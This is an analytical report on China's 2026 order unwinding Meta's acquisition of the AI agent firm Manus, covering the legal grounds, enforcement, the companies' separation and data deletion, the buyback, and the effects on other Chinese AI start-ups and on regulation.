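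Either set of rules could have led to a bill or a fine for the sellers. Officials could also have asked where the sale proceeds went, but none of this would have required Meta to give up Manus.

| Law | Agency | Possible trigger | Remedy | Status in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology export | MOFCOM and the science ministry | Transfer of a listed technology out of China | Licence refusal or penalties; no reversal of the sale | Named by MOFCOM; no announced breach |
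| Data transfer | CAC | Transfer abroad of important data or Chinese personal information | Action against the transfer; no reversal of the sale | Named by MOFCOM; no announced breach |
| Outbound investment | NDRC and MOFCOM | Chinese company's contribution to the Singapore company | Action against the Chinese investor | Named by MOFCOM; no announced breach |
| Foreign takeovers | MOFCOM | Founders' offshore company buying the Beijing business | Refusal of approval | Named by MOFCOM; no announced breach |
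| Competition | SAMR | Harm to competition in China | Prohibition or reversal | Press reports only; no known ruling |
| Tax and currency | Tax and foreign exchange authorities | Untaxed gains or unregistered offshore holdings | Tax due or fines | Press reports only; no announced breach |
| Security review | Security Review Office | Foreign control of a sensitive business | Prohibition and reversal | Order of 27 April 2026 |

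### Why officials chose the security review

Morgan Lewis and O'Melveny give three main reasons for choosing a security review over the other laws. A security review does not depend on a list of controlled technologies, does not require published reasons, and can undo a completed sale. The Security Review Office has not explained its choice, so the lawyers inferred these reasons, though the text of the laws mostly supports them.

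Security review does not depend on a technology list. That is a good reason to prefer it to export control, which would have required officials to match an AI agent to a list entry written for other products. But it does not explain why they chose security review over competition law, which has no technology list either.

The Security Review Office did not have to publish its reasons, which helps explain the use of security review rather than competition law. A published SAMR decision would have had to identify the harm to competition, and outsiders could have compared its reasoning with Manus's almost complete absence from the Chinese market. The Security Review Office published one sentence. O'Melveny makes this contrast only with competition law, so it does not show that secrecy gave security review an advantage over export or data rules.

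Export and data controls could not have replaced security review, because they do not include the power to undo a completed sale. That power does less to explain why officials did not choose competition law, since SAMR can also order a reversal. The three reasons for using security review are convincing only together, because it was the only available tool that combined a broad standard, a power of reversal and no duty to publish reasons.

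O'Melveny also says the security review allowed a "swift surgical intervention". The order came almost four months after Manus announced the sale. That may still have been faster than a competition case, but the difference in evidence probably mattered more.

Security review had one clear disadvantage, which neither firm weighs against these benefits. Officials had to treat the purchase of a company registered abroad as an investment in China. Export control would have avoided this problem if officials had found that a Beijing company had sent a listed technology to Singapore, because the transfer would have started in China. Competition law would also have avoided it, because it looks at effects on the Chinese market. But the Security Review Office published no reasons and its decision could not be appealed, so it never had to publicly defend its claim of jurisdiction, the weakest part of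 its legal case.

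## How the order was enforced and the companies separated

A government can enforce an administrative order only on its own territory unless another country agrees to help, so Chinese officials could not seize shares in a Singapore company or send inspectors into Meta's offices in California. According to *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta nevertheless gave up a company it had already paid for, without contesting the order. The people and companies involved had much more to lose in China than the penalties set by law, and those penalties do little to explain why Meta complied.

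### Legal penalties and practical pressure

Because the Security Review Measures do not provide for fines, a party that disobeyed the order would mainly risk a mark on its credit record, which matters only to a company that needs something from Chinese agencies. Officials could also have acted against the two Beijing companies, Beijing Butterfly Effect and Red Butterfly, but Meta would still have had the Singapore company, its engineers and its subscribers.

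Officials had much more leverage through Manus's three founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao. From March 2026, officials kept Xiao, the chief executive, and Ji, the chief scientist, in China. Meta had bought Manus partly for its people. According to the purchase announcement, Manus's "exceptional talent" would join Meta's team, which Xiao and Ji could not easily do from Beijing. The two men also had a personal reason to want the sale undone, since the restriction was reportedly tied to the review. Press accounts describe pressure on the founders but do not mention their families.

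Meta's exposure is harder to measure. Facebook and Instagram are blocked in mainland China, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad. The revenue table in Meta's 2025 accounts doesn't list China separately, but shows $53.8 billion from the Asia-Pacific region, or 27% of the $201 billion total, based on customers' addresses. That figure should include most of the money from Chinese advertisers, though a Chinese exporter that pays through an American subsidiary would count as American.

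If Chinese advertisers supplied only 4% of Meta's annual Asia-Pacific revenue, they brought the company about as much in a year as it reportedly paid for Manus. Beijing could have threatened to discourage them from buying ads on Meta's platforms, but carrying out the threat would have cut China's own exporters off from foreign customers.

Suppliers were another possible weak point, because Meta relies partly on Chinese manufacturers for its headsets and smart glasses. Reality Labs, the division that sells them, had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025, about 1% of Meta's total. A disruption would have hurt Meta's plans for these devices more than its current income. Published accounts of the case mention no threat to Meta's advertising or supplies, so its exposure in these two areas is only a possible reason why it complied.

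The earlier investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund all depend on business in China and had already received their money from the sale, as Fan and Griffin (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Meta Starts Unwinding Manus Deal by Splitting Operations, Data*. They could not reverse the sale themselves, because Meta now owned the company. But a reversal needs someone to buy the company back, and these three had the cash and a reason to stay on good terms with the regulators. Benchmark, Manus's American backer, was much harder for Beijing to pressure.

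### Singapore and the United States

There is no public sign that any Singapore or American authority helped carry out the order or tried to stop it. Neither government had to take a position, because Meta complied. If Meta had refused, China might have asked a Singapore court to recognise the order. But courts rarely enforce another state's administrative decisions, and this one was a single unexplained sentence from a security body.

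The US government had reason to dislike the outcome, because undoing the sale meant taking Manus away from an American owner and, under the plans reported in the press, selling it to Chinese investors. That resale might have required a review by CFIUS, the US committee on foreign investment, if Manus's staff and customers in the United States amounted to an American business. No account of the case mentions such a review.

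### What the companies had joined by April

According to Davis Polk, Meta planned to operate and sell the Manus service and integrate it into Meta's own products. Much of this had begun by the time of the order. Fan and Griffin report that Manus staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore. Until the end of May, Manus employees had access to Meta's internal data systems, and Meta employees used Manus for internal projects. Manus's customers could connect the agent to Instagram and to Ads Manager, which businesses use to run ads on Meta's platforms.

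Manus had kept its own app, website and subscriptions, as it promised in December. This probably made the separation easier, because Manus still had a working product and paying customers. If Meta had closed the app and moved the engineers into its other AI teams, there would have been much less left to separate.

Manus' announcement gave no date for the sale, but in August its *Service Change Overview* (2026), a help page for customers, called 29 December 2025 "Acquisition Day", starting at midnight in California. A notice published with it states that Meta acquired Manus on that date. A help page is not a contract, and the shares may have changed hands slightly later. But Manus itself treated the day of the announcement as the day its owner changed, which supports O'Melveny's statement that the deal closed in December.

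### The barrier between the companies in June

The first known step in the separation came about five weeks after the order. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Griffin that from the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal work. Employees received an internal memo that described Meta as "sunsetting" Manus, with instructions to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's systems and not to start new ones.

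*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) repeated that Meta had told staff to "sunset the platform". "Sunset" normally means to retire a product, but Meta was ending its own use of Manus, which continued to serve the public. After the order, Manus added data from Similarweb, a web analytics company, and functions from Shopify, which makes software for online shops.

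The links to Instagram and Ads Manager were still available to Manus users in the second week of June, alongside similar links to Gmail and the coding platform GitHub. The barrier covered the companies' internal systems, and software companies commonly offer links to services they don't own, so these links are not evidence that the barrier was incomplete.

Information the companies had shared since December stayed where it was unless someone deleted it. The memo's instruction to move projects implies that Meta kept the work its employees had done with Manus. Meta also still owned Manus.

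### The search for a buyer

The founders were the first possible buyers named in press reports. Bloomberg reported in May that they had begun discussing a buyback at a valuation of at least $2 billion, the price Meta had paid. In June it reported that they hoped to raise about $1 billion, which would have covered no more than half the price. To cover the rest, the founders might have used what they had received from Meta, brought in other investors, or paid in instalments. Fan and Griffin do not explain the difference, and they could not tell whether the discussions had advanced much.

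A plan to buy Manus back from Meta emerged on 19 June. Early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were taking part in the $2 billion buyback, according to the technology news site The Information, as cited in The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In effect, they would be returning money that Meta had paid them a few months earlier.

According to the same report, Manus was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China. This would have gone well beyond reversing the sale, since Manus had been based in Singapore for about six months when Meta bought it. It would also have removed the legal doubt about jurisdiction over future foreign purchases, because a foreign purchase of a company incorporated in China is indisputably a foreign investment within China.

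On 10 July the Financial Times reported that Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder. According to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026), Reuters' sources said Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG aimed to pay at least $2 billion. None of the companies commented. Li (2026), in *Tencent seeks control of Manus*, described Tencent as leading the proposed buyback. Li's title goes further than the reported talks, because the largest of several shareholders may own much less than half of a company and not control it.

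All of these reports put the price at or above what Meta had paid, although an owner that has to sell usually gets less. The parties may have wanted to restore the earlier situation, in which Meta had its money and the investors had their shares, or the buyers may have thought Manus was worth the price. The reports describe plans and talks, and none confirms that Meta and a buyer signed an agreement.

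### The deletion of users' data in August

On 11 August, Manus told its customers in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be an independent company again. Before the separation, it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December 2025. The deletion would run from the morning of 23 August through 24 August, Singapore time. Affected users could download a backup beforehand and upload it again from 25 August.

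The effect on a user depended mainly on the age of the account:

- **Accounts opened before the sale:** Manus kept the account but deleted any task the user had created or changed since 29 December, along with the account's links to other services. If the user had taken out a subscription since the sale, Manus cancelled it and refunded part of the price.
- **Accounts opened since the sale:** Manus deleted everything, including the account itself. It treated older accounts in the same way if the user had changed the email address or other personal details since 29 December.

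Deleting a task also deleted whatever the agent had produced in it, such as websites and slide presentations. Users who had not made a backup lost this work permanently. Manus set no deadline for restoring a backup. For companies with team accounts, only the account's owner could make the backup.

Stanciuc gave the deadline for backups as 24 August, which was a day too late. Manus closed the backup tool at 7:59 a.m. on 23 August in Singapore, when it was still the evening of 22 August in New York. An American customer who relied on the later date would have found the account closed and the data deleted or about to be deleted. Stanciuc also pointed out that Manus had not disclosed how many users the deletion affected or how much data it covered.

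Manus did not name the affected countries. The help page refers to "affected regions", where Manus stopped selling new subscriptions on 11 August and closed the service during the deletion. The notice gives the deadline in Singapore, New York and central European time. This may mean that affected users were in America and Europe, or it may just reflect a large number of customers there.

Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" and did not identify a law. The deletion does not fit the Chinese order well, although the order is the obvious candidate because it required the parties to undo everything that followed the sale. The order covered the whole acquisition, but Manus deleted only some users' data and let the other users continue as before. Chinese rules on sending data abroad are also a poor fit, because Manus had left the mainland market before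 Meta bought it.

The requirements may instead have come from laws protecting users' data. Since April 2025, for example, American rules have restricted transfers of large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data to Chinese-owned companies. Meta, an American company, was about to hand Manus to reportedly Chinese investors. A rule of this kind would explain why Manus chose users by region and deleted only what they had created under Meta's ownership. It would also explain why users downloaded their data and uploaded it again, since they, rather than Meta, would then be supplying it to the new owners.

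This is conjecture, and European privacy law could have had a similar effect. If the conjecture is right, the part of the separation that disrupted customers most resulted from other countries' laws, which applied because China had ordered a change of owner.

### Who owns Manus now

On 1 September Manus announced that it had "formally resumed independent operations" and that its founding team would continue to lead it. The announcement did not mention shares or money. The next day, China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) still described the ownership as uncertain. Founders can run a company without owning most of it, so the return of the old management does not show who bought Meta's shares.

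On 8 October, Manus announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two firms that invest mainly in China. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part as "existing investors", according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Tencent has therefore put new money into Manus, but its reported plan to become the largest shareholder is still unconfirmed.

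The description "existing investors" may suggest that the buyback happened. Meta had said in December that no Chinese ownership would remain, and these three investors had taken their proceeds. If they were shareholders again before the October round, they must have got shares back in between, presumably from Meta. The Chinese announcement apparently used a similar term, since *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) uses 老股东, literally "old shareholders". But companies also use such terms loosely for past backers, so the term alone does not prove that the buyback took place as planned.

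Manus did not disclose its valuation in this round, but earlier reports had it seeking $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). At that valuation, the new money would buy roughly an eighth of the company. Most of the shares would belong to people who held them before the round, and nobody has published a list of those people. The round was far too small to repay Meta $2 billion by itself.

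It is also unclear which company now heads the group. 可, writing for a Chinese business newspaper, names Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology as the parent of Manus. Before the sale, the parent was reportedly a Cayman Islands company. The group may have reorganised itself under a Chinese company, as The Information's report in June had suggested it might. Alternatively, the reporter may have taken the name from the WeChat account on which the company made the announcement, since a Beijing company may be the account's registered operator. Company records could settle this, but the accounts of the funding round do not cite any.

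### How far the earlier situation returned

Chinese law required the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment. The Security Review Office is not known to have declared that they did so, and the best evidence that regulators were satisfied is indirect. By early October, Xiao and Ji were free to leave China, and Manus was raising money from prominent Chinese investors, who would have been very unlikely to invest in a company still in breach of the order.

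Meta no longer runs Manus, and AsiaOne describes the acquisition as unwound, so Meta has very probably given up its shares. Probably not all of them went back to their earlier owners, since Benchmark, which led the last funding round before the sale, is not among the reported buyers or the named investors in the October round. Every investor named in that round has strong ties to China. If Benchmark stayed out, Manus's ownership is more Chinese now than it was just before Meta bought the company.

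No published report establishes who repaid Meta, how much, or when. Meta's accounts do help date the original payment. People familiar with the matter said in January that the backers had already been paid, but Meta spent only $372 million in cash on all acquisitions between January and March. If the backers did receive close to $2 billion, Meta must have paid most of it in December.

The change in Meta's goodwill also suggests that Meta did not first record the Manus purchase in the first quarter. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets, and for a young software company it is usually a large part. Meta's goodwill rose by only $214 million that quarter, much less than would be expected from a $2 billion purchase. For the same reason, the $2.17 billion that Meta still owed for acquisitions at the end of March was probably for something other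 than Manus, despite the similar amount. Part of the Manus price could still have been outstanding, such as payments that depended on the founders staying.

It is therefore not known whether Meta recovered the purchase price. If the buyers paid the $2 billion given in press reports, Meta recovered roughly that price, but not what it had spent on lawyers, integration and eight months of running the company. If they paid less, Meta took a loss that it has not announced.

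The three founders are back in charge, and the team released a second version of Manus on 28 September, four weeks after the separation. This suggests that most of the important engineers came with them, though Manus has not said how many of its employees stayed with Meta. The company had largely left China by December 2025, but it now plans to hire there as well as abroad, according to China Money Network. On 13 October, Manus announced a partnership with the Chinese phone maker OPPO.

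Manus deleted some customers' data from its own systems, and the June barrier stopped new exchanges between the companies. Before that, they had about five months to share data, from 29 December to the end of May. Neither has published an account of what they exchanged or whether Meta erased its copies. According to Manus, customer data did not move to China; it told users in August that it stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

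Meta could return shares and delete files, but it could not undo what its engineers had learned during months in the same company as the Manus team. They may have seen how the agent divides up tasks, which tools it handles badly and what customers use it for. Meta also kept the internal projects that its employees had built with Manus. Whether it kept any of the agent's code is not public.

If the office was worried about losing the company and its engineers, the reversal largely worked, since both are now outside Meta and closer to China than before. If it was worried about an American rival learning how Manus worked, the order may have come too late, because it was issued four months after the sale and Meta did not close its systems to Manus for another five weeks.

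## What was called "officially dead" and what followed for other companies

"As of today, 'the Manus Model' is officially dead," Dermot McGrath told Bloomberg, which published the remark on 29 April 2026, two days after the order. McGrath founded ZenGen Labs, a Shanghai consultancy that advises technology start-ups. Bloomberg Law's headline, *China’s Meta Backlash Renders Manus Model ‘Officially Dead’* (2026), kept the word "model", as did the Miami Herald, which reprinted the whole article.

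Without that word, the phrase becomes a false statement about Meta's purchase. On 29 April the purchase was unlawful in China but still intact. Meta had owned Manus for four months, and the two companies did not begin to separate until June. "Officially" can also mislead, because McGrath is a private adviser and was using the word loosely. The order concerns one transaction and mentions no wider practice.

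McGrath was making a forecast. He thought policymakers saw the Manus manoeuvre as a template that could lead China to lose its best AI companies. In the same article, Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée said that Manus might not be strategically important, but that the case would serve as a warning to later start-ups with more sensitive technology.

### Why founders and investors liked the Manus model

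The Manus model is to build a technology company in China, move it to Singapore or elsewhere abroad, and then raise money from Americans or sell to them. Manus was not the first to make such a move. A Bloomberg article in The Edge Singapore describes Jianfeng Lu, who left Nanjing in 2019 to set up the AI start-up Wiz Holdings in Singapore. He raised money from international funds and never sold in China. He also ran an online chat group for Chinese entrepreneurs who wanted to follow him.

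Jenny Xiao, a partner at the San Francisco investment firm Leonis Capital, told Bloomberg that preparing such companies for American buyers had become "a full-fledged industry" and that Manus was the first to be sold.

Money was the main attraction. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes "China-shedding" to the valuation gap between Chinese AI companies and their American rivals, which Chinese investors could not close. Access to technology mattered too. Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reported that Manus could not get the advanced Nvidia chips it wanted. Its investors also believed it had to leave China to keep working with American models such as Claude.

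Investors had their own reasons to push companies out of China. According to Morgan Lewis, the American investment rules of January 2025 made pension funds and other large institutions nervous about holdings in China, so they pressured venture capital firms, which required start-ups to restructure. Their contracts with start-ups could require a company to move its key staff abroad, close its Chinese operations and stop serving Chinese customers. Some also required the company to buy back the investor's shares if a regulator acted against it. Manus moved staff abroad and blocked mainland users, but its contract with Benchmark is not public, so it is unclear whether Benchmark demanded either step.

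The approach worked less well for Manus than its admirers supposed. People who spoke to Bloomberg said that during the US Treasury's inquiry, officials asked whether Communist Party cadres had visited Manus's offices and whether its agent ran on Chinese models. They said the scrutiny curtailed an effort to train a smaller model in-house from Chinese open-source ones. Costs then rose so much that Manus had to look for a buyer. If this is right, Manus sold itself partly because taking American investment had made US officials suspicious of it.

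According to the same article, the relocation of staff in July 2025 alarmed officials in Beijing, but they eventually agreed to it on condition that Manus keep close ties to China's technology sector. In Bloomberg's January account, regulators had merely believed that the company would keep such ties. If Manus broke a condition, that would help explain why Beijing reacted so strongly to the sale.

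The claim is uncertain because it comes from unnamed people and nobody has published the terms. One of them said only that the understanding may have ended with the sale. It is also unclear which ties officials expected to last, since Manus was cutting off its mainland users at about the time of the move. Still, if there was such a condition, officials had tolerated the company's departure from China and objected only when an American company bought it.

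### American money by permission

The first restriction on other companies required approval for American capital in funding rounds. Bloomberg reported three days before the order that the requirement came from the NDRC and other agencies, which it did not name. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the restriction stemmed from the Manus sale and was meant to keep American investors out of sectors sensitive for national security.

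This was guidance to individual companies, and the report cites no published rule, so the legal basis and the procedure for getting approval are unknown. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*, and neither the NDRC nor MOFCOM answered Bloomberg's questions.

Only two companies reportedly received the guidance by name: Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, and StepFun, a model developer in Shanghai. Reuters corrected its summary of the report to say that regulators had "decided on" restrictions for ByteDance, not "told" the company about them. The Standard's version still has the earlier wording.

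The planned restriction on ByteDance also concerned secondary sales, in which an existing shareholder sells shares to someone else and the company receives no new money. Bloomberg later wrote that Beijing had barred ByteDance and Moonshot from taking American capital without approval, which therefore describes Moonshot's case better than ByteDance's.

The guidance goes further than the Security Review Measures in two ways. As reported, it applies even if the investor does not gain actual control, so it can cover a small stake that carries little influence. It also targets Americans specifically, while the Measures apply to foreign investors in general.

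Bloomberg's phrase, "capital of US origin", could cover only direct investment by American firms, or it could also include money from American pension funds and university endowments. Those investors have supplied much of the venture capital in Chinese technology for two decades, often through funds whose managers are Chinese.

Some fund managers had already begun to separate American money from other investors' money. ZhenFund, one of Manus's early backers, set up one vehicle for American investors and another for everyone else when it sought about $300 million for its latest fund. Managers designed these parallel funds so that Americans could opt out of sectors their government restricts. The funds could also help a start-up that has to keep American money out to satisfy the Chinese government.

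### Offshore holding companies and Hong Kong listings

The pressure on offshore holding companies came from another agency, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), and began before the Manus order. It affects "red chips", companies registered abroad that control a business in China through shares or contracts. They could list abroad without Chinese approval until March 2023, when it became mandatory.

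In March 2026 the CSRC said it was examining the "necessity and compliance" of red-chip structures, particularly newer ones. According to Withers, it had in some cases asked companies to dismantle them before listing, either in comments on their filings or through informal "one-to-one guidance". Bloomberg reported on 29 April that StepFun and other AI and robotics firms had received such instructions, and that at least three investment houses were discussing with founders whether to dismantle their companies' structures.

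Unlike companies that follow the Manus model, most red chips keep their staff and business in China and list in Hong Kong to sell shares to the public. Like Manus, they have an offshore parent, so their owners can sell the whole group by transferring the shares of one foreign company. If the parent moves to China, a foreign buyer has to acquire a domestic company, and the Security Review Measures indisputably apply. Bloomberg saw the CSRC's campaign and the guidance on American capital as signs of the same worry about technology leaving China. Withers reports that the CSRC's stated concerns were unclear ownership and regulatory risk.

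By November the CSRC had turned its case-by-case guidance into something closer to a rule. It told law firms that red chips established after the 2023 rules must move their legal home to China before they can list abroad, people familiar with the guidance told Reuters (*Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China*, AsiaOne, 2026). One of them said the CSRC took a tougher stance because most applicants had failed to convince it that they needed an offshore structure. The guidance was confidential, and the CSRC did not immediately comment.

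Approvals of Hong Kong listings by red chips have fallen steeply, though the figures for 2025 conflict. AsiaOne reports that the CSRC approved six in 2026, up to late November, compared with 50 in 2025. It also cites the law firm Han Kun's finding that a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings approved in 2025 involved offshore holdings, or about 26 companies. The two counts may use different definitions, but six is far below both. The offshore structures may not explain the whole decline, because the CSRC has also slowed approvals more generally since September.

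There was at least one prominent exception. Momenta, a self-driving technology company incorporated offshore, won approval in June to list in Hong Kong (Qi, 2026, *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*). It was founded in 2016, so it may count as one of the older companies that the November guidance spares.

### A new rule on leaving China

The State Council's Regulation on Outbound Investment, in force since 1 July 2026, gave McGrath's forecast legal support. The Security Review Office had to treat Meta's purchase as an investment in China. Under the new regulation, officials can examine a company's departure from China without waiting for a foreign buyer.

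Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains four provisions that bear on the Manus model:

- Article 2 covers individuals resident in China as well as companies, so it can reach founders who own shares in a foreign parent.
- Article 13 forbids investors to transfer controlled technology abroad without permission, including by relocating technical staff or training people overseas.
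- Article 15 creates a security review of outbound investment.
- Article 28 lets the authorities order the sale of an investment after it has gone ahead.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, companies had treated relocating engineers as a grey area, and article 13 removes that ambiguity. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, goes further in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026). It argues that deals and restructurings entirely outside China, wherever the companies are registered, may face review if they could affect Chinese national security. The firm doubts that "offshore washing" can continue.

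Article 13 of the regulation applies only to technology that other laws already control, and the export catalogue did not clearly list AI agents when the regulation took effect. Further rules must still define the scope, procedure and thresholds of the new security review and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the treatment of foreign shares that individuals already own. A founder who moved abroad before July 2026 therefore can't yet tell what the regulation requires.

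The Manus order did not cause the regulation, which the State Council had approved ten days earlier, on 17 April, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. Yu Zhiguo of the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun told Caixin Global (2026) that the regulation had gone through several drafts and was not a response to any single case. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* mentions speculation that Manus added momentum. Both accounts could be true, because Meta announced the purchase almost four months before the approval, early enough to influence a late draft.

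### Whether companies may still expand abroad

State-linked Yuyuan Tantian said in its headline that blocking the purchase was not about restricting AI companies from going global. According to a translation by Geopolitechs, the commentary added that companies that respect the red lines can continue with financing, expansion abroad and international cooperation. Global Times, a party newspaper, argued that clear security limits would reassure foreign investors who follow the rules. MOFCOM had said on 2 April that it supported cross-border business that complied with Chinese law, according to Asia Times.

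Yuyuan Tantian's commentary contradicts McGrath less than it appears to. It objected to the Manus model, in which a company develops technology in China, moves its corporate structure offshore and sells itself whole to a foreign technology giant. It defended overseas expansion by Chinese companies that open foreign subsidiaries and remain under Chinese control.

The commentary's assurance about financing is harder to accept. If Bloomberg's report of 24 April was right, some companies already needed permission to take American money, even if they respected the red lines. The commentary also does not define those lines beyond this case. A founder could reasonably conclude from it that opening a Singapore office was safe and selling to Meta was not, but would learn little about the many arrangements in between.

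Singapore has not offered such founders any protection. On 6 July its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's intervention had not violated Singapore law and that a company's home government decides whether it may relocate (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). Registering in Singapore may still help a company with customers and banks, but the minister's answer suggests that it will not protect it from Chinese intervention.

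Relocated companies may also have a problem with American regulators. Morgan Lewis argues that before the order, a start-up that had cut its formal ties to China could plausibly say that the American investment rules no longer covered it. The order weakened that argument by showing that Beijing could still undo such a company's deals. American regulators might now reason that a company over which Beijing claims authority is still Chinese, wherever it is based, which would make it harder for Americans to invest in it.

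The argument is plausible, but Morgan Lewis gives no example of American officials reasoning this way. The Treasury had questioned Benchmark's investment in Manus a year before the order, so its suspicion of a Chinese connection did not depend on Beijing's action. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that the United States issued its first fine under the outbound investment rules in October 2026, over a Chinese robotics AI deal. This shows that Washington enforces the rules, but Peng does not report whether the robotics company had moved abroad, so the fine is not evidence for the argument about relocated firms.

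### What companies did from May to December 2026

StepFun made the most visible change. In April, it converted itself into a Chinese joint-stock company, and Bloomberg reported that it was moving its structure back to China. By June, it had dismantled its red-chip structure and was preparing to list the Chinese company directly in Hong Kong, according to ifeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). In November, AsiaOne still described the move as under way, so some of the work may have remained unfinished.

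After returning to China, StepFun raised nearly $2.5 billion in May from investors that included the Chinese electronics companies Huaqin and ZTE and a Hong Kong government investment company, but it has not listed. StepFun and Infinigence, which supplies computing power to AI developers, suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong after China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Shanghai's party chief, Chen Jining, on 24 November. Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans*, relays this from Reuters, which cited two people. Chen had championed both companies, so StepFun's dependence on official support became a problem even though it had avoided the risks of an offshore structure.

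Moonshot also grew after the reported guidance. In March it had sought money at a valuation of about $18 billion. By July it was completing a round at more than $30 billion, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026) reported that in September Moonshot was considering a $5 billion Hong Kong listing, with Western banks among the organisers. Banks that arrange a listing do not necessarily invest in it, and it is unclear whether the guidance would restrict American purchases of Moonshot's shares once they trade publicly.

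DeepSeek never followed the Manus model, but its fundraising shows how much money had become available in China, and on what terms. In June it raised $7.4 billion in its first outside round. Commercial investors agreed not to sell for five years and received no voting rights, while a state AI fund received voting rights and faced no ban on selling. By October DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion more, with Tencent's backing, according to Peng. After the separation, Manus turned to investors with strong ties to China, and it is reopening its Beijing office.

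These are the best-known companies in the field, and smaller ones may find it harder to replace American investors. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, estimated in October that Chinese AI start-ups had access to only a tenth of the funds available to their American rivals. American money therefore remains attractive to them after the order.

As a precaution, Chen Tianqiao, a billionaire who made his fortune in online games, barred his Chinese and American operations from sharing information or code and limited staff movement between them, he told Bloomberg. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that a start-up it calls MicoMind distanced itself from American business after Beijing warned AI founders against transferring talent abroad.

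Chinese AI companies have continued to open offices in Singapore. One reason, according to a supplier quoted by Fortune (2026) in June, is that researchers at some of these companies can't leave China without telling the government, so the companies need local employees to deal with foreign customers. The sales staff work abroad while the researchers stay in China, which is almost the reverse of what Manus did.

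None of these companies has sold itself to an American buyer, as Manus did. This weakly supports McGrath's forecast. According to Xiao, Manus was the first to complete such a sale, so a second within seven months was far from certain even without the order. The new terms for funding and listing are better evidence that the order and the measures around it changed companies' behaviour, because StepFun went to considerable trouble to reorganise itself and may have incurred a large tax bill.

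Some founders hope to avoid the problem by incorporating overseas from the start, so that they never have a Chinese company to move. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, reported in April that many were doing this. Bloomberg's sources described small start-ups that were considering Singapore or Silicon Valley for the same reason and planned to employ engineers in China only as a low-cost back office.

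That would remove two of the facts that lawyers used to connect Manus to China: the old Chinese parent and the later transfer of its technology. But if Beijing judges a company by where its software comes from, a start-up with a foreign address and a programming team in China could still face the same review when an American buyer makes an offer. A founder who lives in China could also come under the outbound investment regulation as soon as the foreign company exists.
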